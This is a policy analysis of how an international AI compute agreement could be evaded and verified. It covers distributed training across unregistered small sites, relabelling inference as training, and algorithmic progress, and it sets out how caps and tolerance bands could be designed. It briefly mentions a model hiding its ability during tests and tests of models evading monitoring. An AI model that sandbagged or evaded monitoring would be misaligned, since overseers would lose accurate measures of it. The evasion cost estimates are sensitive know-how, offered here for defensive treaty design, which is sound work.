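Splitting a training run across sites has legitimate uses. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish between a developer that uses several clusters and a community whose members each contribute machines. They suggest the community version could, for example, allow training on private data that would otherwise be off limits and keep AI from being concentrated in a few hands. Large companies link their data centres because one site may not have enough electricity.

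The total capacity of all the sites too small to register is what matters for an agreement. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids networking such sites together for a banned run, but its registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to each site or network that inspectors can identify. An inspector who found one small site would see what looked like a lawful cluster, and its owner could claim it was one.

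In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) found in a simulation that sites below every proposed registration limit could jointly exceed every training threshold in the comparison. Rahman works at the institute that published the draft treaty, so the study is partly a test of colleagues' work. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for 10²⁴ FLOP, where the draft treaty's ban begins; $31 million for 10²⁵, where the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties; and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶, the threshold in California's law on frontier AI.

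The price rises much faster than the compute because coordination wastes a larger share of the compute as the number of sites grows. The first tenfold increase in compute costs about 19 times as much, and the next about 120 times. The models would also be worse than models trained with the same compute in one data centre. Rahman estimates that the largest run would produce a model about as good as one from a well-planned run in one data centre with a fifth of the operations.

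These figures rest on a long extrapolation. The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so the smallest scenario is about twice that size and the largest about 200 times. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then extrapolated them by a factor of 10 to 300. Rahman regards the basic finding as robust but the exact values as very uncertain at the top of the range. Some assumptions also favour the evader, since the simulation supplies unlimited fresh training data and lets a run last up to two years, while the chance of discovery keeps growing. Even with six-month runs, though, Rahman's scenarios comfortably exceed the thresholds.

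The two-year limit itself results from restraint. Rahman calculates that in today's market a run longer than about four and a half months is a waste, because a rival who starts later with better hardware and methods will overtake it. Under something like the draft treaty, progress would be slow enough to make a two-year run worthwhile. Rahman's calculation quantifies the difficulty with Seferis and Fist's last assumption.

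Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) is more sceptical about the near future. It found that the largest runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold at the frontier, so catching up would take more than five years if both trends lasted. Epoch AI doubted that such projects could gather enough hardware this decade. But it was studying start-ups and volunteers with limited money. A state could buy the hardware, and it would be trying to pass the agreement's limit rather than catch up with the frontier. The largest run in the survey had already reached about 60% of the draft treaty's 10²⁴ limit.

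Rahman recommends a chip registry with location checks, rewards and protection for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections, and registration limits based on memory as well as computing speed. The institute has since written those limits into its draft. Rahman does not recommend capping internet speed or monitoring internet traffic, because he thinks determined developers would get around these measures too easily. Financial investigators could also help, at least with the expensive scenarios.

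MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a summary published before the full study, concludes that chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections together make it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret. That seems too confident for the cases that matter most here. In Rahman's own ratings, no countermeasure rates above "medium" against a state, and whistleblower programmes rate "low" because insiders in another country's secret programme are hard to reach. MIRI's argument also relies on there being tens of thousands of sites, each with visiting technicians. A $1.6 million operation would involve far fewer people who could expose it, and financial investigators would be unlikely to notice it. Location checks need features that current chips lack and that engineers often cannot add later.

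### Shifting permitted compute towards training

*Inference* means running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. The draft treaty allows it for existing models, and a recipient that accepts access to AI infrastructure as a benefit would presumably want it mostly for inference. Much of the same hardware can also train models, so a party could gradually raise the share of chip-hours at registered sites that goes to training, and a chip count cannot detect that change.

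If a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents moved just 1% of them (1,000) to training, it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five weeks, by the rough arithmetic used earlier. The share of compute used for training also changes in the ordinary course of business. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025, after giving research, which includes training, a larger share in 2024.

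Better hardware also frees capacity. Epoch AI's figures show that in the year to mid-2026 the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. On those numbers, a site that matched the average gain per unit of compute and served the same customers as before would have over 40% of its compute to spare. The operator would have done nothing wrong by having spare compute, but the provider would want to know how it was being used.

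The line between inference and training is also unclear. Barnett notes that it reflects how developers work now, and that a model can become more capable by running for longer on each problem. Reinforcement learning, which improves a model by scoring its attempts at tasks, consists largely of running the model to produce those attempts. In one project that Epoch AI describes, inference used four times as much compute as the training step it supplied. If an agreement limits "training" without specifying which of these activities count, a party accused of a violation can argue that its activity was not training.

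Data centre operators could notice these steps first, followed by inspectors with access to the machines. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings such as power draw and memory use to distinguish training from other work. Their accuracy was 98.2% overall, but only 43% to 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. Even at 98.2%, a site running a thousand jobs a day would get about eighteen wrong labels a day, if its mix of jobs were similar.

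Inspectors can also check declared inference by repeating it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a paper by Naci Cankaya showing that a second machine can reproduce a model's outputs exactly, given full details of the set-up. An inspector could therefore rerun a sample of jobs to confirm that they happened as declared, but some chip-hours would remain unconfirmed.

If nobody trusts the monitoring, Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm that they are off. That works for a general halt, but in an inducement regime it would amount to revocation, because the chips would stop providing the services the recipient signed up to get.

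### Better algorithms

A recipient can move closer to the forbidden capability without changing its hardware, because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability can fall. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year, so a fixed cap becomes looser whether or not anyone cheats.

Falling compute needs have an unusually good innocent explanation, because AI researchers normally work on improving algorithms and many of them publish. A country could benefit by reading other countries' papers, so it makes little sense to treat falling compute needs as a breach in themselves. An agreement can forbid certain research, and Barnett thinks some such restrictions are probably necessary if a halt is to last more than a few months.

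Few outsiders would see a breach. Governments could keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly, but this fails if researchers move to a country that refuses to cooperate. A state that will not open its military data centres is unlikely to open its classified research programmes, even if it has nothing to hide. Barnett sees one advantage for inspectors in that relatively few people can advance the frontier, so their colleagues might notice if several of them disappeared. Inspectors would lose that advantage if AI systems could do the research themselves.

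MIRI's summary also covers a paper by Aaron Scher that lists more than twenty ways to verify limits on research, including international search warrants and reviews of training code. Automated reviewers could read the code first and pass only suspicious cases to people, which would protect trade secrets. Whistleblower protection is the easiest to set up because it needs no new technology.

Research also leaves some trace in the compute records. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went on experiments rather than final training runs. A recipient working hard on algorithms would probably run many modest experiments at its registered sites. Inspectors might see them, but permitted work on narrow, safe systems can look much the same from outside, so inspectors would need to know what the experiments were for.

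Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and losing track of hardware as only difficult to recover from. Better algorithms also make every other step more valuable. Suppose a recipient has hidden 2,000 H100-equivalents, shifted another 2,000 from inference, and found a way to train one model across both. The total of 4,000 is well below the danger line of 10,000. If the recipient's researchers then cut the compute needed for training by 60%, the 4,000 can do the work that previously took 10,000. At the slowest rate of progress Barnett cites, that cut would take less than a year. The inspectors counting chips and the monitors watching workloads would each have seen only 2,000, a fifth of the danger line.

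## Choosing what to count and where to set the threshold

The inspectors in the last example missed the danger because it built up in several quantities at once and each team watched only one. The quantity that drafters choose to limit determines which small steps a recipient can take without breaching the agreement.

Ideally, inspectors could measure the quantity being counted without the recipient's help, the recipient could not easily distort it, and a given amount would stay equally dangerous for the life of the agreement. Nobody has found a quantity that meets all three conditions.

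| Quantity | How a provider measures it | How a recipient could game it | Effect of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per training run | From records that the data centre keeps | Split the run, or relabel part of it as inference | The same FLOP buys more capability |
| Chips, in H100-equivalents | By counting them and checking chipmakers' sales | Divert chips, or understate the opening stock | Each chip achieves more |
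| Memory on the chips | From the chip's specification, once inspectors find the chip | Use chips with little memory and accept slower training | The same memory supports a more capable model |
| Pretraining loss | By running the half-finished model on a fixed text | Make the score look worse | The score already reflects them |
| Capability after training | By testing the finished model | Hide ability during the tests | The score already reflects them |

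The physical quantities are easier for an outsider to check, but they go out of date as algorithms improve. Loss and capability remain useful measures when that happens, though an inspector needs access to the model to measure them.

### Compute, chips and memory

Most existing rules count FLOP per run. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both single out models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A per-run rule has to define a run, because developers spend compute on pretraining, reinforcement learning and generating artificial training data for both. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that it took a further post to establish that this figure included reinforcement learning.

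Chips are easier to define, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues still has to specify which chips to count together. Its registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, applies to each cluster. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on a job together. Home internet connections are almost always slower than that and the links inside AI clusters are faster, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident.

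The original definition measured only speed, and some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, runs about a third as fast but came in a version with the same 80 gigabytes of memory. Fifty of them would have stayed just under the limit while holding 4,000 gigabytes, over three times as much as sixteen H100s. Memory matters in distributed training because each site works alone for long stretches and must hold the model, or a large piece of it, in memory.

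In April 2026 MIRI therefore added memory to the definition. Owners must also register a cluster if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount on sixteen H100s, however slow the chips are. An evader who could have put fifty A100s at each site without registering can now put only sixteen. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale network and requires five times as many sites.

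MIRI describes the amendment as closing the loophole, which overstates its effect. Training across small sites is still possible, and in the cheapest cases, where Rahman put the hardware at under $2 million, doubling the cost would not deter a government. But the amendment places almost no burden on honest people, and memory is hard to disguise because manufacturers build it into the chip package. Slow chips with large memories were the best buy for evaders under the old rule, because a rule that counts only one attribute tends to favour hardware that is weak on that attribute and strong on the others.

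### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 the two leading American AI companies argued in public about limiting a model's measured ability instead of its inputs. They were discussing limits that companies would adopt for themselves, but their arguments also apply to a treaty.

A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then practises tasks through reinforcement learning. *Pretraining loss* measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability *pᵢ* to each piece of text that came next, the loss is the average of −ln *pᵢ*. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a model that always gives the right continuation a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. A lower loss or perplexity means better predictions.

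On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity. Developers would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, backed the measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify where the first limit should lie, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

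Perplexity has an advantage over compute for this purpose. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a staff member at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who was speaking in a personal capacity. They considered perplexity a much better measure because a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research had come from using compute more efficiently. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning starts, which gives them an early warning.

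*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses of a perplexity limit that Pachocki acknowledged. Scores are hard to compare between companies, they are detached from tests of what a model can do, they leave out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go. These points are a useful checklist for any threshold. A limit on compute makes comparison easier, because an H100 is the same chip in every country, and it can cover every stage of training if the drafters define it that way. But FLOP are just as detached from what a model can do, and nobody knows the smallest amount that would produce a dangerous one. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss, and no one has predicted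 this for FLOP either.

Anthropic's chief scientist replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the figures and published Anthropic's own, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most damaging is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the reply, gives the numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, and scores 137. A limit forbidding loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

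Kaplan also argues that a developer can easily make its loss look worse, for instance by changing the last phase of pretraining, and still get an equally strong model after reinforcement learning. Customers never see the loss, so nobody would pay less for the product. Making a capability index look worse, however, means selling a worse product or lying to the testers. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example of the problem with loss. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be very capable. An auditor would catch that, but subtler cases, such as a company switching to a different training objective for what may be good reasons, might have no clear answer.

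The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining would push companies into heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Among four recent Claude models given the same later training, those with larger pretrained bases showed less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan treats this as preliminary, since the largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested. The important point for a drafter is that a company under a cap on loss will shift its effort to whatever the cap leaves out, like the evader who buys slow chips with large memories.

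Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding tests of finished models, of their ability to evade monitoring, and of how far AI speeds up AI research. That is sensible for companies that want people to believe them, but Kaplan's point that nobody will deliberately sell a worse product assumes that there are customers. A state that receives inducements under an agreement and builds a model for its own use could submit a weakened version and lose nothing. Testing is also getting harder for honest developers. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

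Most importantly, inspectors cannot score a secret model. An agreement meant to survive incremental defection therefore has to cap something they can find without the recipient's cooperation, and chips are the best candidate. Loss and capability scores are still useful for deciding how many chips are dangerous. The provider can get these scores from its own companies, which know how much compute it took to reach a given ability this year and last year.

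### Deriving the cap from the danger line

The danger line is an estimate about the world, and drafters can't negotiate it. The cap is a rule, and they can derive it from the danger line by asking how far a recipient could get while apparently complying. A recipient may hold everything the cap allows, plus whatever it has hidden. It can then start adding openly, or carelessly, until the provider notices and manages to stop it. The total must still be below the danger line at that moment, so:

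cap = danger line − what could stay hidden − (additions per month × months the provider needs to respond)

Suppose the recipient in the running example asks for an allowance of chips outside monitored sites, so that its universities can run their own machines. The danger line is still 10,000. The provider's intelligence agencies think as many as 4,000 could already be hidden, and the recipient could move another 1,000 a month out of the sites. Inspectors count once a quarter, so a removal could go unnoticed for three months. The provider then needs a month to establish what happened and another to act. The recipient could move 5,000 chips in those five months, so the largest safe allowance is 1,000.

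If inspectors counted every month, the provider could respond in three months and the allowance could be 3,000. A recipient that wants a larger allowance therefore has a reason to accept more frequent inspections, which the provider can point out during negotiations. But if 6,000 chips could be hidden and inspectors still counted quarterly, the sum would come to minus 1,000. Even a cap of zero would then be unsafe, and the provider would have to find the hidden chips, respond faster, or decline to sign.

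Both subtracted amounts should be the worst credible values, because a recipient planning to defect will choose the worst case for the provider. They should also include every route to the forbidden capability. Chips that a recipient could quickly switch from inference to training count as additions, even though they never leave the building. The response time runs until the additions stop, which may be well after the benefits stop.

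The provider can set the inquiry line low enough that honest recipients cross it now and then, because asking questions takes little effort. Its distance below the cap should depend on the measurement error, which also determines the tolerance band.

Scher and colleagues' draft has both kinds of line under other names. Its "Strict Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP is a cap. Its "Monitored Threshold" of 10²² FLOP works like an inquiry line but is stricter, since developers need approval for any run between the two. The draft's chip and FLOP limits do not quite match. By the rough arithmetic used earlier, a cluster of 16 H100s, which nobody has to register, could complete a 10²² FLOP run in about three weeks. The run would be illegal without approval, but inspectors would have no reason to visit. Drafters who set limits in both chips and FLOP should check whether a cluster under the chip limit could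 exceed the FLOP limit.

### The nuclear comparison

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material, has long had an official threshold called a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of material at which nobody can rule out that a state could make a bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, and for highly enriched uranium it is enough to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. These figures allow for material lost in manufacture.

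The wording is useful for AI because it sets the line where a bomb becomes possible rather than likely. Drafters who wait for proof that some amount of compute is dangerous will set the line too high. Even with this wording, the IAEA may have set its own line too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and critics have argued for decades that a competent designer needs far less than the IAEA's 8.

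The IAEA pairs this with a *timeliness goal*, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts. Inspectors have to check material more often the closer it is to use in a weapon. They aim to detect a diversion within a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, within three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and within a year for material that would first need enrichment or irradiation.

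For AI, the equivalent of that conversion time is the length of the training run, about a hundred days in the running example. If a recipient took all 10,000 chips the day after a quarterly count, the next count would come about ninety-one days later, and the provider would have nine days to act. Under the stricter 10²⁴ limit, the same chips would finish a run in less than four days, too fast for any schedule of periodic counts. A provider worried about breakout at that level needs to monitor the chips continuously or set the danger line far below 10,000.

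The IAEA's job is also easier because eight kilograms of plutonium, unlike a fixed amount of compute, is no more dangerous now than it was fifty years ago.

### How better algorithms use up the margin

Suppose drafters cap compute at a tenth of what the forbidden capability requires. If better algorithms reduce that requirement by a factor of *g* each year, it will fall to the cap after ln 10 ÷ ln *g* years. That takes about 5.7 years when *g* is 1.5, about 2.1 years when *g* is 3, and less than seven months when *g* is 60, the top of the range of estimates that Barnett cites.

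There are reasons to think a capped recipient would progress more slowly than the frontier, so 1.5 may be less optimistic than it looks beside a range that starts at threefold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a technique makes a 10²⁰ FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times as efficient. A recipient confined to small runs would gain less from each new paper than the large developers who wrote it. Effective restrictions on research would slow the recipient's progress further.

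Progress could also speed up. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. The decline also may not be smooth. Larsen and colleagues point out that a cap on models does not stop researchers from finding better methods, so unused progress accumulates. If someone leaks or steals those methods, a recipient could gain several years of improvement in a week.

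Anthropic's disclosure is the best recent evidence of how far the compute requirement has fallen. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks algorithms have driven so much of the recent progress that a developer with no limits on its research might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on any run. Some readers, including backslashN, took this as very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another forum user replied that the statement covered only "most" of the year's models, so the largest might have used more.

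The draft treaty's ban starts a hundred times lower, at 10²⁴. If the danger line were at 10²⁶, that margin would last about 4.2 years at threefold progress per year. If it were at 10²⁵, the margin would last about 2.1 years. The lower figure is possible, since many of the Claude models used far less than 10²⁶. The forbidden capability may also need much more compute than today's best models used, which would leave more time, but nobody knows how much more.

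Kaplan adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and artificial data. This is a reason to cap a recipient's total stock of chips, since a limit on single runs would not restrict this other work.

The margin shrinks faster than these figures suggest when part of it is already taken up. In the version of the example with monthly counts, 4,000 chips could be hidden, 3,000 could be added before the provider responds, and the allowance is 3,000. As the danger line falls from 10,000, the allowance has to fall by the same number of chips. At threefold progress the danger line reaches 7,000 in about four months, and after that even an allowance of zero is too high. At 1.5-fold progress this takes between ten and eleven months.

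Slow defection also gets easier. If the danger line falls threefold a year and the recipient removing 625 chips a quarter can use the better methods, its hidden stock crosses the line in the fifth quarter, at 3,125 chips, instead of the sixteenth. If the line falls 1.5-fold a year, the stock crosses it in the eighth quarter, at 5,000 chips. In both cases, this happens before the middle of the third year, which was the provider's deadline for deciding whether to revoke.

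### Revising the cap

The obvious remedy is to lower the cap as the danger line falls. To keep the ratio between them constant, the cap would have to halve about every seven and a half months if progress is threefold a year, or every 20 months if it is 1.5-fold. Scher and colleagues would let the thresholds change after the agreement takes effect. They also want few states to have a say in modifying the agreement, so that it can adapt quickly, and their proposed Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China.

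A recipient would have reason to object to that. It would have agreed to a certain amount of restraint in return for set benefits, and other governments could then demand more restraint without asking it. It might also have to give up chips that it bought legally. The provider can fairly reply that a cap that falls only as fast as algorithms improve leaves the recipient able to do everything it could do on the day it signed. But the recipient's capabilities would then stay fixed, and it would notice if those of the countries setting the cap kept growing.

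The recipient also has no good way to check the reason for a cut, because the evidence that the danger line has fallen consists mostly of training records that AI companies keep secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that publishing the company's compute figures had a competitive downside, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the regulatory threshold to 10²⁵ FLOPs. McCandlish thinks this would cover more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals' because Anthropic trains more efficiently. A provider could require its own companies to disclose such figures and base each revision on them. A recipient would accept that more readily than an unexplained number from a rival's intelligence service.

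Revisions also create new excuses. When the cap drops, chips that were legal put a recipient over the limit, and it can claim for months that it is still shipping them back or waiting for parts. A timetable written into the original agreement weakens that excuse because the recipient will have known the date for years. Under the timetable, the cap also falls unless the parties agree to hold it, so a recipient cannot keep an outdated limit by refusing to discuss a new one.

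A fixed timetable forces drafters to guess the rate of progress in advance. If they assume 1.5-fold a year and the true rate is threefold, the gap between the danger line and the cap halves every year, and a tenfold margin is gone in a little over three years. If they assume threefold and the true rate is 1.5-fold, they cut the cap each year by twice the factor needed, and a recipient with a legitimate grievance is more likely to withdraw. The timetable can set a default rate and allow adjustments in either direction based on disclosed training records, but cuts to the cap should be easier to make than increases, because raising a cap immediately releases whatever unused progress has built up beneath it.

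The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that states will sometimes accept such a procedure. Its parties can tighten the reduction schedules for chemicals already on its list by a two-thirds vote, which binds every member without a new ratification, and they have done so several times. But industry was finding substitutes for those chemicals, and a state that gives up compute has no comparable substitute.

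## Setting the tolerance band

A cap is an exact number, but inspectors can only measure a recipient's holdings roughly. In the running example, a compliant recipient's unexplained balance is above zero in half of all quarters by chance. If the provider revoked the benefits after any positive balance, a compliant recipient would have one chance in 65,536 of keeping them for four years.

A site might also breach the agreement by accident, for example by sending a rack of chips to an unregistered repair shop, or by restarting a faulty training job and letting its total run past the limit. More careful counting would not remove these breaches, because they are real. A provider that punished all of them would weaken the recipient's reason to comply, since the recipient would expect to lose the benefits whatever it did. A tolerance band avoids this, but it also gives a dishonest recipient room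 to cheat.

### False alarms and detection in one quarter

Let *T* be the width of the band in chips and σ the standard error of one count, which is 1,000 in the example. The provider treats a quarter as a breach if the balance exceeds *T*. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the false alarm rate for one quarter is

1 − Φ(*T*/σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of readings that fall below a point *z* standard errors above the average. If the recipient has removed *d* chips, the average reading rises by *d*, and the chance of detection becomes

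1 − Φ((*T* − *d*)/σ)

With a band of two standard errors, or 2,000 chips, the false alarm rate is 2.3% a quarter. This is often called the 95% level, because about 95% of readings fall within two standard errors of the average. But only missing chips count against the recipient, so only half of the remaining 5% are false alarms. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) makes the same point about limits on nuclear tests.

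Over sixteen quarters, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶, where *p* is the chance of a false alarm in one quarter. The table compares an honest recipient with one that removes 625 chips every quarter.

| Width of band | Honest recipient flagged in one quarter | Honest recipient flagged within 16 quarters | Cheat flagged in one quarter | Cheat flagged within 16 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
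| 1,000 chips (one standard error) | 16% | 94% | 35% | 99.9% |
| 2,000 chips (two) | 2.3% | 31% | 8.5% | 76% |
| 3,000 chips (three) | 0.13% | 2% | 0.9% | 13% |

None of these bands is satisfactory. The narrowest flags almost every recipient, honest or cheating. The widest rarely flags anyone, and even a recipient that removes all 10,000 chips has an 87% chance of never crossing it.

The bottom row also depends on the far tail of the normal curve, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned that real errors almost certainly do not follow the curve closely there. If a clerical error, such as a misfiled delivery, pushed the balance past 3,000 in one quarter out of a hundred, the chance of falsely flagging an honest recipient over four years would rise from 2% to about 17%.

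### What the band does to deterrence

Suppose the provider revokes all the remaining benefits, worth *B*, whenever the balance exceeds the band. An honest recipient already faces some risk of this, so what matters for deterrence is how much a removal adds to the risk. For a small removal of *d* chips, the addition to the recipient's expected loss is about

*d* × *B* × φ(*T*/σ)/σ

where φ(*z*) = e^(−*z*²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the normal curve at *z* standard errors. With benefits worth 100, a band of two standard errors makes the first small excess cost the recipient about 5.4 per standard error, that is, per 1,000 chips. A band of three makes it cost about 0.44. Widening the band by 1,000 chips therefore cuts false alarms about seventeenfold and deterrence about twelvefold.

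In the earlier example, 10,000 hidden chips were worth 64, or 6.4 per 1,000 if the value is spread evenly. To deter the recipient from hiding even one chip, the benefits would have to be worth about 119 under the narrower band and about 1,440 under the wider one. The second figure is over twenty times the value of what the recipient is giving up.

Larger removals add to the risk faster than the formula suggests, because they push the reading towards the thicker part of the curve. Under the band of two, removing 625 chips gains the recipient 4, against an expected loss of 6.2. Only removals below about 170 chips gain more than they are expected to lose, and sixteen of those would hide fewer than 3,000 chips. Under the band of three, the expected loss from removing 625 chips falls to 0.7. A recipient that judged each quarter separately would then do best to remove about 1,100 chips a quarter,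 and would reach the danger line in the tenth quarter. A wide band can therefore let a recipient defect faster as well as more safely.

The narrower band deters only while the recipient has enough benefits left to lose. If the provider delivers the benefits in equal instalments, less than 65 remains from the seventh quarter on, and a step of 625 chips is worth taking again. That step is also worth taking if the recipient expects the provider to act on only half of its flags, because the expected loss is then 3.1 from the start, less than the gain of 4.

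An honest recipient can lose benefits too. If the first flag ends them for good, the recipient can expect to receive about 85 of the 100 under a band of two standard errors and 99 under a band of three. It may ask for compensation in advance or decline to sign. Setting the inquiry line at one standard error and reserving revocation for larger excesses could reduce this risk. An honest recipient would then have to answer questions two or three times in four years.

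A better remedy is to reduce σ. If two teams counted independently every quarter and averaged their results, the standard error would fall to about 700. A band of two standard errors would then be about 1,400 chips wide, with the same false alarm rate as before. With that band, the first small excess would bring a loss of 7.6 per 1,000 chips, more than the gain. The teams would have to be independent, because a mistake in a shared conversion table would appear in both counts.

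### What economists found about noisy agreements

Economists have studied the same problem in cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to limit output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not what its rivals produce, so a low price may mean that a rival has cheated or only that demand was weak. The firms limit output as long as the price stays above a trigger level. If it falls below, they all compete for a set number of periods and then return to limiting output.

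If the firms choose the trigger and the length of the punishment well, none of them gains by cheating, so every price war in the model results from weak demand. The firms can work this out, but they still have to go through with the war, because cheating would become profitable if they excused low prices. Similarly, a provider in an AI agreement with a well-designed band would sometimes have to cut benefits to a recipient that it believed was innocent. A government would find that hard to defend at home and harder to explain to the recipient.

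Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, worked out the best trigger and punishment length for such a cartel. In general, the firms should produce more than the output that would maximise their joint profit, and noisier demand never makes it best to produce less. A cartel that relaxes its restraint in this way loses some profit, but an AI provider can allow more chips outside monitored sites only while the cap stays clear of the danger line.

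Later work compared frequent, mild punishment with rare, severe punishment. In a passage quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), the economist David Pearce explains that punishing a wider range of outcomes more mildly is generally less efficient, because the wider range is worse at telling good behaviour from bad. The same holds in the running example, where a band of three standard errors would deter a small excess as well as a band of two if the penalty were twelve times as large. An honest recipient would then lose about 1.6 a quarter to false alarms instead of 2.3.

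But the penalty would have to be worth over 1,200, and a provider can't withdraw more benefits than it gives. Sanctions could increase the penalty, but probably not twelvefold. The limited size of the benefits therefore forces a provider towards a narrow band, with its false alarms.

Roy Radner's work on employers and contractors is more encouraging. An employer sees results but not effort, and results depend partly on luck, so in a single period the contractor can slack and blame bad luck. *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship* (Radner, 1981) showed that if the relationship lasts long enough, the two can come close to full cooperation, with neither able to gain more than a small amount by departing from it. *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) extended the result to people who value the future less than the present, as long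 as they are patient enough. The employer judges results over a long stretch and punishes only a shortfall larger than an allowance for bad luck.

Sixteen quarterly counts may be too few for Radner's results to apply, and a government that expects a decisive advantage from AI may not be patient. *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025) found that keeping readings secret until the end of a review can help, but that the gains are small when the parties are patient, so a provider would probably lose little by showing the recipient each count.

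Hidden chips move a recipient closer to a danger line, which the cheating in all these models does not do. A firm that overproduces earns extra profit for that period, and a worker who slacks saves some effort. If a provider suspended benefits for a year and then restored them, as a cartel ends a price war, the recipient would still have its chips unless the provider had also recovered them.

### The 150-kiloton limit

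The United States and the Soviet Union had to decide what to tolerate when they limited nuclear testing. In July 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons. Neither country ratified it until 1990, but in 1976 each announced that it would observe the limit.

According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, the weapons laboratories wanted to test as close to the limit as possible, and a device could turn out more powerful than its designers intended. The Soviet Union therefore raised the idea of an understanding about mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* gives the text, under which "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not be a violation, though either party could ask for consultations about them. The United States added that it would review each breach to make sure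 it was not part of a wider attempt to exceed the limit.

Allowing a set number of breaches a year is already a crude way of adding up results over time. But the negotiators did not define "slight" in kilotons, and their understanding covered explosions that accidentally exceeded the limit, although most of the trouble came from errors in measuring their size.

American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, using a scale based largely on explosions in Nevada. The rock beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the energy, while the cold, solid rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than an American one of the same size. The analysts had to correct for this but did not know by how much. Data on past explosions would have helped, but the treaty provided for exchanging it only after ratification, which the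 Senate resisted partly because it doubted the measurements.

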